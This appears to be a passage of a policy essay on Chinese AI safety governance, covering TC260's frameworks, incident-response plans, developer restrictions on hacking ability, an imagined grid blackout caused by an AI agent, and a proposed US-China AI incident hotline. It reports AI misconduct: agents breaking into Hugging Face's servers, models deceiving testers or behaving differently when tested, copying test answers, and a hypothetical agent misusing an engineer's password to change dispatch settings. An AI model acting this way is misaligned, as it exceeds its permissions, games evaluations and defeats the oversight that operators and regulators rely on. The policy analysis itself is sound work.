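TC260's first Framework followed that September, with its scenario of an AI that copies itself and seeks power. The scenario resembles the Beijing red lines closely enough to suggest influence, though TC260 could have found the same ideas in the international literature, where they were common. By 2026 the overlap had grown. Framework 3.0 covers AI that improves itself, acquires resources without permission, deceives its testers and launches cyberattacks, which correspond to four of the five red lines. TC260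 uses weaker language than the scientists, describing risks to manage rather than limits that no system should cross.

The scientists' later statements were more urgent. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, they warned that loss of human control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all humanity. In Shanghai in July 2025, they wrote that some AI systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety controls.

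In November 2025, a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published proposals from about 40 Chinese and foreign experts. Zeng Yi, then at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. The experts proposed common restrictions on AI in sensitive weapons fields, shared testing and early warning across borders, and international emergency procedures that could suspend dangerous experiments or halt a model's deployment. AI Safety in China observed at the time that official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, so experts were still leading the discussion with little help from political leaders. Xi gave the discussion more political support, at least in public, with his speech eight months later.

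At the July 2026 forum in Beijing, Zeng said that his team had catalogued 176 kinds of negative human behaviour and had so far seen fewer than 30 of them in large models. He therefore thinks many risks have yet to appear. The count is suggestive, but models will not necessarily acquire the remaining behaviours, so it is a poor basis for a forecast.

China also created a body to represent it among the world's AI safety institutes. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) began in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, as a network of existing Chinese institutions. It was created partly to give foreign officials a Chinese counterpart to talk to, since Britain and other countries had already set up institutes to study advanced AI.

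In September 2025, Geopolitechs predicted that a new World AI Cooperation Organization would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety abroad, while the CAC kept control of domestic regulation. Later events favour the prediction. In July 2026, Xi announced that the organisation had been established in Shanghai, and TC260 names it in Framework 3.0 as an authoritative platform for international cooperation. But Xi described it chiefly as a means of promoting AI development and governance and of answering calls from developing countries. Such an organisation may bring governments together well but still be a poor substitute for a technical institute that tests models for signs that they resist control.

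### Why many officials rank other dangers higher

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published the clearest contrary evidence on 24 November 2025, when it proposed ranking risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Severe and likely risks that already exist come first. Leaks from chatbots in some industries are a medium priority because they are common but do limited harm. CAICT gave medium-to-low priority to self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability across most tasks). It judged the possible harm very high but thought the danger unlikely in the near future and the technology immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

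CAICT's method may mark a danger down twice for depending on immature technology, since that dependence also makes the danger unlikely in the near term. CAICT also published the ranking more than four months before Anthropic announced Mythos and eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, when there was less evidence that agents would break out of a test. By CAICT's own method, overstepping would now deserve a much higher priority. The priority of self-aware AI need not change, because none of the incidents involved it. Wang's warning in 2026 and CAICT's ranking in 2025 can both be reasonable, since they concern partly different risks.

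CAICT also found that Chinese tests of AI safety pay more attention to compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions. CAICT's own benchmark, which narrowed to hallucination, fits this pattern. But the CAICT research that ChinAI translated lists failures of "value alignment", in which a model's goals no longer match what people want, among the unknown risks of rapidly improving models. People from the industry and public security ministries helped write that report.

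Brian Tse's comparison of AI with electricity and the car is consistent with this. Tse told AFP that Beijing does not see AI as a "god-in-a-box" and that its policy concentrates on present harm to people and society. The comparison fits how officials treat overstepping, since governments have long experience with useful machines that injure people when they fail, but it fits escape badly because nobody expects an electricity grid to resist repair. Tse also named the automation of AI development as one reason the subject had risen on Beijing's agenda, and TC260 raises the same worry in Framework 3.0, published the same week.

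Sheehan and Singer concluded in October 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk, in both rhetoric and practice. The rhetoric has changed since then, but TC260 ranks innovation as its "first priority", which suggests that China still puts development ahead of risk.

### Three readings of official concern

Foreign observers disagree about why Chinese officials talk about loss of control. The officials may fear a catastrophe, want to protect Party rule, or hope to gain a diplomatic advantage. These motives can coexist, but each would lead officials to act differently.

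If China's talk of loss of control were mainly diplomatic, it should appear mostly before foreign audiences and at convenient moments, and have little effect at home. Some of the evidence fits that description. The first Framework was meant to carry out a foreign policy initiative, and TC260 publishes each version in both English and Chinese. China Daily quoted an expert named Hong as saying that the 2025 version aligned China further with international norms. Xi made his most important remarks at an international conference, where he also offered developing countries 5,000 training places and criticised the misuse of national security. According to Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, China worries that other countries will use "security" as a tool to restrict its technology, and that worry would give the government good reason to appear responsible about safety.

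The timing is less convincing evidence of a message to Washington. TC260 published Framework 3.0 ten days before Xi was due to meet President Trump, but it had released both earlier versions during the same annual cybersecurity week in September, which is enough to explain the date. Sheehan and Singer noted that a week after the 2025 release, China took a different initiative to the United Nations, about spreading AI through the economy. Wang gave the 2026 warning to Chinese reporters at a domestic event, and the first Framework led to Chinese technical standards. Diplomacy explains some of how officials present the warning, but not why they also give it at home.

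If the second reading, protection of Party rule, is right, the strictest measures should concern political content, and officials should worry most about whatever weakens the state's authority. This has largely happened. Political content has driven the binding rules, and Chen Yixin put political security first among his six risks and left out loss of control. The investor Kevin Xu told AFP that AI safety issues do not go viral or reach the courts in China as they do in America. One would also expect this from a government that prefers to manage public alarm.

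But a desire to censor would not by itself give officials a reason to worry about AI that copies itself or improves its successors. Sheehan and Singer write that an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's, which connects the two concerns. They are probably right, but this makes the reading hard to test, because a government that wants no rival power would fear a runaway AI, and build much the same emergency switches, whether it cared more about humanity or about itself.

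If Chinese fear of catastrophe is real, concern should grow as evidence accumulates, appear in documents meant for Chinese institutions, and lead officials to make some sacrifices to reduce the danger. So far, the evidence supports the first two predictions. TC260 described loss of control as a possibility it could not exclude in 2024, and it pointed to reported incidents in 2026. The worry has also spread beyond computer scientists. In late 2025, an expert at a leading national security think tank warned of humans losing control over AI, according to AI Safety in China.

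The evidence so far goes against the prediction about cost. Officials have asked for monitoring, human approval and emergency switches, which companies can add while still building more capable models. In their public statements on loss of control, they have not asked developers to stop once models reach some level of capability. Most plausibly, the fear is sincere, especially about agents, but not yet strong enough to override the desire for growth.

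In an essay published in late 2025, Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, cited scientists' warnings that superintelligent systems might threaten human survival and argued that the law should contain a "safety valve". This would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of a particular high-risk technology, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou expects such a provision only after a comprehensive AI law, and he admits that Chinese lawyers do not agree that the country needs one.

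## Chinese rules and emergency plans for AI incidents

At a study session in April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts this call among several signs that the country is preparing for emergencies caused by AI.

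Work on emergency plans for AI incidents had started before Xi's speech. TC260 published a draft emergency guide for generative AI in December 2024. In February 2025, the government's new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security as areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Xi's call gave this work political weight, and a State Council white paper on national security later promised a rapid response to dangers from new technologies.

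Zhang and colleagues infer from the list that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. The list is weaker evidence than they suggest, because monitoring is a way to notice danger early and the list also includes leaks of network data, which rarely kill anyone. The listing matters more because it gives AI a place in a system that officials already know. The Emergency Response Law sets out four phases for any emergency: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery. China has used these phases for floods, industrial accidents and epidemics.

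### TC260's emergency guide

TC260 issued the final version of its guide on 22 September 2025 and built it on the same four phases. The guide is a recommendation to companies that provide generative AI services. AI Safety in China groups the incidents in the guide into harmful content, data leaks or tampering, and cyberattacks on the AI service itself. Zhang and colleagues count ten categories, which TC260 took from an existing national standard on cybersecurity incidents.

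A company grades an incident by the importance of the service or data affected, the loss to business and the harm to society. The most serious of the four grades covers events such as AI misinformation on a scale that threatens national security. A mass leak of sensitive personal data belongs to the second grade. The company then works through four steps:

1. It prepares by writing a response strategy, forming an incident team, deciding who alerts whom, and holding drills.
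2. It monitors the model's inputs, outputs, parameters and traffic in real time, with automatic alerts.
3. When something goes wrong, it classifies the incident, activates its plan and reports to regulators. It limits the harm, for example by suspending the service or retraining the model.
4. Afterwards it audits what happened and revises its plans and training.

The procedure closely follows China's existing standards for cybersecurity incidents, so security staff should find it familiar. Both of the guide's examples of serious incidents concern information, and it clearly wasn't written with blackouts in mind. A company could still give a blackout a high grade for its harm to society.

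The guide barely covers the dangers that worry Chen Yixin and the CAC. According to AI Safety in China, it mentions AI-enabled cyberattacks only briefly, and does not mention loss of control or other dangerous kinds of misuse. It treats a model that explains how to hack as a source of harmful content. The newsletter expects that companies could later apply the same procedures to more extreme risks. That is plausible for suspending a service, which works the same way whatever the model has done, but less so for monitoring, because a filter that looks for forbidden text would not detect an agent using someone else's password.

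### Grading and agents in Framework 3.0

The guide grades incidents after they happen, whereas TC260's Governance Framework grades AI applications beforehand so that their owners can match the precautions to the danger. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* traces the grading principles to the 2025 version, and they form Appendix 1 of version 3.0. TC260 says to consider where people use the AI, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it.

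These three factors can conflict. A homework chatbot may have a hundred million users but little ability to harm them, while an agent in a single control room has a handful of users and could black out a city. A grading system that added the three factors together would rate the agent too low. TC260 still has to turn the principles into working standards. In April 2026 it listed the grading of AI applications and the safety of agents among its priorities for the year, according to AI Safety in China.

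Appendix 2 is a framework for managing the risks of agents. In the body of the document, TC260 divides those risks into four groups, which an agent in a power company would face as follows:

| Group of risks | Example in a power company |
|---|---|
| Identity and permissions | The agent uses an engineer's credentials to open a system that should be closed to it |
| Reasoning and planning | It misunderstands an instruction, or someone hijacks its goal |
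| Calling tools | A plug-in it relies on returns false readings |
| Memory | It acts on a record that an intruder altered weeks earlier |

The division is useful because each group needs a different precaution. Narrow permissions would stop the first example but would not help against false readings. TC260 also writes separate guidance for people who develop models, build applications, run them and use them. A power company that adapts a supplier's agent may have three of these roles.

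More detailed work on agents is under way. In March 2026, TC260 created a working group for AI safety, led by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. Its vice-chairs include people from CNCERT, CAICT and a police research institute. aisafetychina describes a 90-page standards report that lists 11 threats from agents and proposes eight new standards. Until TC260 finishes such standards, a company can satisfy the Framework in many ways or ignore it.

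### The May 2026 opinions on agents

The government's May 2026 document on agents is a set of "implementation opinions", a form of policy that ranks below laws, regulations and departmental rules. Some readers have misunderstood its legal force. *China's new AI rules*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, discusses it together with measures on AI companions and other human-like services. Those measures are binding and took effect in July 2026, as the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (July 2026) records.

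The wording of the original, which the newsletter Sinocism printed in Chinese and English, fits that status. The opinions describe safety and controllability as a bottom-line requirement for agents, but they mostly tell officials what to support, strengthen or encourage. Their plans for better software include developing tools to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. A company that installs an agent without such tools does not violate the opinions.

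The opinions support mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security. Energy is not among the examples, although the opinions encourage the use of AI agents in power dispatch. The list is open, so the energy regulator could still ask for a mandatory standard, but the opinions promote agents in the electricity grid more clearly than they restrain them.

### Deadlines and the Cybersecurity Law

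The binding duties come mostly from ordinary cybersecurity law. Under the 2021 Regulations, operators of critical information infrastructure must report major incidents to their sector's regulator and the police. The deadlines for serious cybersecurity incidents run from one to four hours, according to a ChatGPT answer that Cowhig published in September 2026. That answer would be weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the CAC's 2025 measures on incident reporting, which give infrastructure operators one hour. According to the same answer, the authorities can punish late or false reports and concealment.

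China's one-hour reporting deadline is short by international standards. Zhang and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California allows 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. But these foreign deadlines apply to the companies that develop AI models, while China's applies to the infrastructure operator, who may know very little about the model involved.

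China revised the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025 and added an article on AI, Article 20. The new version took effect in January 2026, according to Merits & Tree. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical guidelines, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It also encourages the use of AI for cybersecurity. AI Safety in China notes that it creates no new obligations for developers and does not mention the use of AI in attacks. The article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, where general aims are expected. It gives regulators a legal basis for stricter rules later, but it would not change what anyone has to do during an incident.

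### Limits that developers set themselves

Two Chinese developers have restricted models because of the models' hacking ability. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai finished GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back its weights because of the cybersecurity risk. The model had found flaws in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai also offered to use a GLM model to scan the code of open-source projects for flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

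Z.ai presented the model as a benefit to defenders, with some justification. Hugging Face had used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after the safeguards on American models blocked its requests. Delaying the public release gives defenders time to fix the vulnerabilities the model can find before attackers have it. But Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights are public, it cannot control how people modify the model.

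On 24 October, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro and would publish the weights by 4 November (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The company removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the exercises it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score. It wanted to keep the model's general programming skill.

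The restrictions had a modest effect. The model scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 90.5% for a version without the restrictions, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the Reuters story. The restricted model failed twice as often, but it still did better than its predecessor. An attacker could also try to restore the missing skill with further training.

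Moonshot said it aims not to publish open weights that would raise the absolute limit of cyber ability. This is a sensible rule for one company, since a model no better at hacking than those already available adds little to what attackers can do. But if every developer measures itself against the others, the permitted level rises whenever one of them releases a more capable model. Chinese regulators had not published a limit that would have required either company to hold back, so the next developer can decide differently.

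### Frontier safety policies as preparation

Zhang and colleagues propose to replace such decisions with commitments that developers make in advance. In a frontier safety policy, a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for, what result counts as a threshold, and what it will do when a model crosses it. For example, a company might promise to keep the weights of any model private once the model can break into a well-defended network unaided. The company then has to repeat the tests at set intervals during development.

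The proposal fits the first two phases of China's emergency system, with the written policy serving as preparedness and the repeated tests as monitoring. Zhang and colleagues compare the proposal to building codes that prevent fires, rather than fire escapes. They want Chinese regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make the policies compulsory for developers of the most advanced models.

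In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a risk management framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" for hacking, biological threats and loss of control. A developer that approaches a yellow line should add protection and oversight before it continues. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed looser safety commitments in December 2024, which cover testing before release and throughout a model's life. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking, but it did not publish the results.

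A written threshold would have made the decisions on GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro easier to judge, because outsiders could have compared those decisions with an earlier promise. Companies would also find it harder to relax their standards just before a profitable release. The main weakness is that developers would run most of the tests on their own models and would want them to pass. Some models can now also detect when they are being tested and behave differently, as TC260 warns.

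Zhang and colleagues accept that Chinese rules on generative AI still deal mainly with content and conventional security, but argue that the rules set useful precedents. Public AI services already need a security assessment, and developers test against numerical standards. This gives reasonable grounds to think that regulators could extend those methods to hacking or loss of control, but it does not show that they want to. A failed test in those areas could delay a leading Chinese model.

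### An imaginary incident at a power company

Suppose a provincial electricity company, an operator of critical information infrastructure, uses an AI agent to diagnose faults and plan repairs. A supplier built the agent on an open-weight model, and it runs on the company's own servers. At two in the morning, while trying to finish a diagnosis, the agent finds an engineer's stored password, enters the dispatch system and changes some protection settings. Several substations disconnect, and 300,000 homes lose power.

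By then, the company could already have skipped checks that might have prevented the incident. China's 2023 measures on generative AI require registration and a security assessment for services offered to the public, so an agent used only by the company's staff probably went through neither. TC260's grading principles would have recommended strict precautions because the agent works in the electricity supply, but the grading was voluntary.

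Between two and three o'clock, the staff on duty try to restore the supply. The company has an hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident, but the staff are likely to suspect faulty equipment first, so nobody may recognize the incident for much of that hour. A cautious manager would report at once and correct the details later, but one who fears blame for a false alarm might wait for proof and miss the deadline.

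If the company has recognised the problem, the energy regulator and the police should know by three o'clock. Who is responsible for what then depends on the cause. If an intruder hijacked the agent, the police have a clear role. If the agent acted by itself, there may be no crime to investigate, and the incident looks more like an industrial accident, which the energy regulator would naturally lead on. The CAC coordinates, and CNCERT can help with the technical work. The regulator, the police and the CAC could lose valuable time if each waited for another to establish what had happened.

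The technical response is fairly simple in this case, because the power company controls the servers and can switch the agent off. However, TC260's emergency guide is of little help to the company, because it is written for companies that provide AI services, and here the supplier sold the software but does not run it. The power company has to carry out the guide's main step, suspending the service, although it may never have prepared or practised a plan for doing so.

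At six in the morning, someone should be checking who else has the same agent. The supplier knows its customers and could warn them directly. The model's developer does not know who downloaded it, and the one-hour deadline does not apply to it because it has not had an incident on its own network. Yet the developer may be the only party that could say whether the model has misused passwords before. This is the largest gap in the response, and the European and Californian rules on developers are partly meant to fill it. Other grid companies would probably depend on a public warning from CNCERT or MIIT.

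Later that day, before reconnecting the dispatch system, engineers check every setting the agent could have changed. In the following weeks, the company reviews the incident, keeps the agent's logs for investigators and reports its conclusions to regulators. The public may learn about the blackout but not that an agent caused it, and foreign companies that use the same model may never hear about the incident.

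The response would be different if the agent had called a model on a Chinese provider's servers. The provider would have logs and could cut off the agent. TC260's guide is written for such companies, so guidance works best for the agents that are already easiest to stop.

### Fast mobilisation and untested plans

Chinese authorities can act together quickly and reach many users and companies, and their response to OpenClaw is the best example. MIIT's vulnerability database issued a warning about the software on 5 February 2026. CNCERT followed in mid-March, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for users. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, running and removing OpenClaw, and an industry alliance tested the cloud platforms that offered it. WeChat users forwarded a newspaper report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times.

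The CAC has also enforced rules on a large scale. Merits & Tree reports that in the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal content. In October, China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributed tighter enforcement to rules on labelling AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors.

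These successes are only partly relevant to a blackout. About five weeks passed between the first warning on OpenClaw and the one from CNCERT, which is reasonable for advice about risky software but far too slow for an attack in progress. The campaign concerned content that regulators have long been used to finding and deleting. In both cases the authorities could choose when to act. Neither case tested whether an energy regulator, the police and the CAC could agree on what an AI agent was doing while the power was off.

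State experts are cautious about readiness. CAICT wrote in a report dated January 2026 that defences for AI are still exploratory, that testing has become harder, and that traditional management methods adapt poorly to AI. Officials have since begun to address the testing problem. CAICT's benchmark, which had narrowed in 2025, now includes deception, loss of control and safety in fields such as energy, although its first results of 2026 covered only agents on personal devices. On 18 May, CNCERT announced an AI cybersecurity testing initiative under the guidance of several agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity* (2026).

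Voluntary standards are a more serious weakness than slow officials. Officials mobilise after someone notices a problem, but a power company has to restrict an AI agent's permissions and practise manual operation beforehand. A large state-owned company may follow TC260's advice because its regulator can judge it by the Framework, but a small waterworks with few security staff has less reason to and is also less likely to notice that an agent has exceeded its task.

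China may adopt binding rules. In July 2026 the state planning commission promised to speed up work on an AI law. Legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences want such a law to require developers to monitor extreme risks, give early warning and prepare for emergencies, including crises that begin with loss of control or cascading failures. In November, officials announced a plan for safety standards that would cover AI from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, says the plan responds partly to the fear that AI could escape human control, but gives no timetable.

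## Cooperation and suspicion between China and the United States

However well Chinese officials handle an incident at home, they cannot see what an American laboratory's agents are doing, and American officials have the same difficulty with China. The case for a direct line between the two governments has four steps:

1. An AI system that nobody controls, or a criminal or terrorist group with a capable model, could damage infrastructure in either country.
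2. The victim might take the damage for an attack that the other government had ordered.
3. It might retaliate before investigators had established the facts.
4. Early contact could supply those facts and prevent the retaliation.

The evidence for the first two steps is good. An open-weight model works equally well against either country. It is also easy to imagine a victim blaming the wrong party. Hugging Face could not at first tell who had sent the agents into its servers, and a Chinese electricity company facing the same uncertainty would have had an obvious suspect in the United States.

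The third step is more doubtful. Governments often take months to blame anyone publicly for a cyberattack, and they have rarely answered one with force. They might act faster if the power failed during a confrontation over Taiwan, when each side already feared the other would strike first.

The closest known case comes from a CNN report about the American war with Iran, which the Chinese commentator Wang Zhiyuan (2026) retells in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*. An intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the resulting report wrongly said that the ship was taking parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and rejected it. CNN had four sources for the story, and the Pentagon declined to comment. The case shows that an AI system's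 mistake can bring the two countries close to a clash. It is weaker evidence that a hotline would help, because an American caught the error and a Chinese assurance about the cargo might not have persuaded anyone.

The fourth step assumes that the other government knows the facts. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face break-in ended to connect it to its own tests. If the victim had been Chinese and Beijing had called Washington during that week, an American official might have mistakenly replied that no American company was involved. A line of communication between governments therefore depends on companies monitoring their agents and reporting what they find.

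### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to them the previous November. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The delegations issued no joint statement, and the talks did not become a regular series. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

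The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue, but American analysts were less positive. The summit's best-known result was a Board of Trade for goods that neither side considers sensitive, and CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* observes that this left AI, export controls and critical infrastructure "outside the room". The presidents had discussed AI separately, however. On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would hold talks on AI before Xi's visit to Washington.

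Wang suggests that the cargo ship led to the agreement on an AI channel, because CNN's story, the negotiations and the announcement followed one another within about a week in September. But Reuters had reported the plan for talks two months earlier, so the publicity cannot have started the talks, though it may have added urgency.

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The next day he told CNBC that the two sides had agreed to open a hotline, which Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) calls an "incident line" (事件专线).

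Chinese officials took longer to confirm the hotline. On 24 September a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry whether China had agreed to it. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred the reporter to earlier statements and the responsible department, according to TMTPost's *中方是否已同意建立中美人工智能安全对话机制？* (2026). That day the Commerce Ministry said only that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Both governments announced the hotline on 26 September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington.

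### What the incident line covers

The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the channel in one sentence, as does the Chinese version in Xinhua's short bulletin *Urgent* (2026). Bessent added some detail in a speech on 10 November, summarised in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

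| Date in 2026 | Who described the line | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | Bessent | AI incidents that could affect national security |
| 26 September | White House | "SI incidents" |
| 26 September | Xinhua | "AI-related incidents" |
| 10 November | Bessent | Prompt alerts about serious incidents involving a country's own models |

The White House said both presidents had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (SI), but Chinese statements kept using "artificial intelligence". The difference is probably only in the label.

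More importantly, Bessent defined an incident by its effect in September and by whose model was involved in November. Suppose a gang uses an altered Chinese open-weight model to shut down waterworks in Ohio. The September description plainly covers this. Under the November one, someone has to decide whether the altered copy is still China's model, and a victim that cannot identify the model does not know whether the rule applies. The November description is also about governments that give warnings, but the case for cooperation depends equally on a government under attack being able to call and ask a question.

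Bessent leads for the United States, while Wang notes that no Chinese official or agency had publicly taken charge of the telephone line. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the line, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert.

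Finance officials can negotiate such a line, but they are poorly placed to staff it around the clock. The US cyber agency CISA and China's CNCERT would be more natural technical contacts because both already deal with intrusions, but they would need quick access to political leaders and the armed forces. China's Foreign Ministry said the two countries had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If the military channel and the AI line carried different accounts of the same blackout, they could add to the confusion.

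A working communication line is also useless if one side refuses to answer. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined.

### The November meetings

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They were warm and hugged briefly, but disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Xi urged the two countries to address AI security risks together. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

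BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo is an aggregator, and the phrase could mean anything from a shared test to a polite statement. Bessent was more specific on 20 November, when he told CNBC that both presidents wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is broader than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons but also looser. Human participation may not be a sufficient safeguard, since most of the people who took part in the decision to intercept the cargo ship believed the chatbot.

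None of this put the incident line into service. On 23 November the Brookings Institution was due to hold a discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two countries were moving forward with the dialogue and the emergency channel. In late November, officials had probably agreed to the line but still had to work out the details. The next obvious deadline was the presidents' fourth meeting of the year, planned for the G20 summit in Miami in December.

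### What the line would need

China and the United States first need to agree on which incidents warrant a call. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the two countries have no shared criteria for which incidents deserve notice and no common idea of how to respond, according to EconoTimes. He pointed to Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model of crisis communication. The comparison is limited because a missile launch is rare and unmistakable, whereas the British research organisation CLTR recorded 306 incidents of out-of-control AI in July 2026, according to Wang. That is about ten a day, and officials who received a call about each would soon stop paying attention.

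But if officials waited for proof of serious damage, the call would come too late to prevent retaliation. It might be better to call when an agent has entered computers in the other country, or critical infrastructure anywhere, and its operators cannot confirm that they have stopped it. This rule would have covered the July break-in if Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, and it would have excluded Kimi K3's copying of test answers from GitHub.

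The caller also needs facts that are safe to share. These could include the addresses of the machines involved, the time the activity began, the stolen credentials to cancel, and whether anyone has switched the system off. Security companies already publish much of this after an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warned that distrust could hinder them.

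Information about unknown software flaws would be the hardest to share. The victim needs to know which flaw the agent used to fix it, but the calling government's own spies may be using the same flaw. That government could advise the victim to disconnect a particular type of device as a temporary precaution, without describing the flaw. This would work for some devices but be very disruptive for others, such as those that run a power grid.

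Finally, the government receiving the call needs a reason to believe it. A telephone line alone achieves little, because a guilty government would probably also claim an accident. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Chinese officials think an accident and an American attack are equally likely, and Washington calls to say it was an accident. If an innocent government would always say so and a guilty one would do so 95% of the time, the call raises the probability of an accident only from 50% to 51%. If Washington also provides test records that an innocent government could always produce and a guilty one could fake one time in ten, the probability rises to about 91%.

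An admission is easier to believe than a denial because the government making it accepts blame. If a government calls to say that an AI agent is its own and explains how to block it, the victim can also check at once whether the advice works. Calls about minor incidents, made outside a crisis, would help too, since each accurate warning makes the next one more credible.

### Chinese objections

An incident line could reinforce the fear Sun Chenghao described, that other countries use "security" to restrict Chinese technology. If Beijing reported that a Chinese model had broken into foreign computers, American officials could cite the report as grounds for banning Chinese models. Chinese companies would then have a reason to keep the next incident quiet.

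The timing of American measures has strengthened suspicion. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of someone else's. China denied the charge but still attended the talks. Washington then tightened its limits on AI chips shortly before the Shenzhen summit, and analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new curbs could test the relationship.

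American negotiators kept chip controls out of the AI talks, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. That made an agreement easier, but many in China see the controls themselves as the security problem. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) said that Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that further restrictions would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

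Li Yan has complained about an "exclusive AI club." If only American companies and their partners can use the strongest closed models to find flaws, a Chinese official who receives an American warning also has few ways to check it. Beijing weakened its case somewhat in October, however, when it proposed export controls on its own AI technology.

Some Chinese officials also say that the United States is turning AI into a weapon. Chen Yixin cited the war with Iran as an example, and the cargo ship story partly supports the charge, since it describes American forces preparing to act on a chatbot's error. The charge is weaker if it is meant to apply only to the United States, because hacking has also been traced to Chinese operators. A government that believes its rival is building AI weapons may want a hotline for that reason.

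Beijing also cares about who sets the rules. Wang says the two sides had not agreed on who decides whether an incident is a serious threat to national security, and that China wants to prevent the United States from deciding alone. When a reporter suggested that the bilateral dialogue followed an American model, Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI. He described the talks with Washington as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity" (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)). Defining the threshold for a serious threat jointly would address much of this objection, with little disadvantage to either government.

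### American objections and Volt Typhoon

The most serious American objection is that Chinese hackers have already entered the systems that a hotline is supposed to protect. In May 2023 Microsoft reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named Volt Typhoon, had broken into organisations in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. Guam has large American military bases that would matter in a war over Taiwan.

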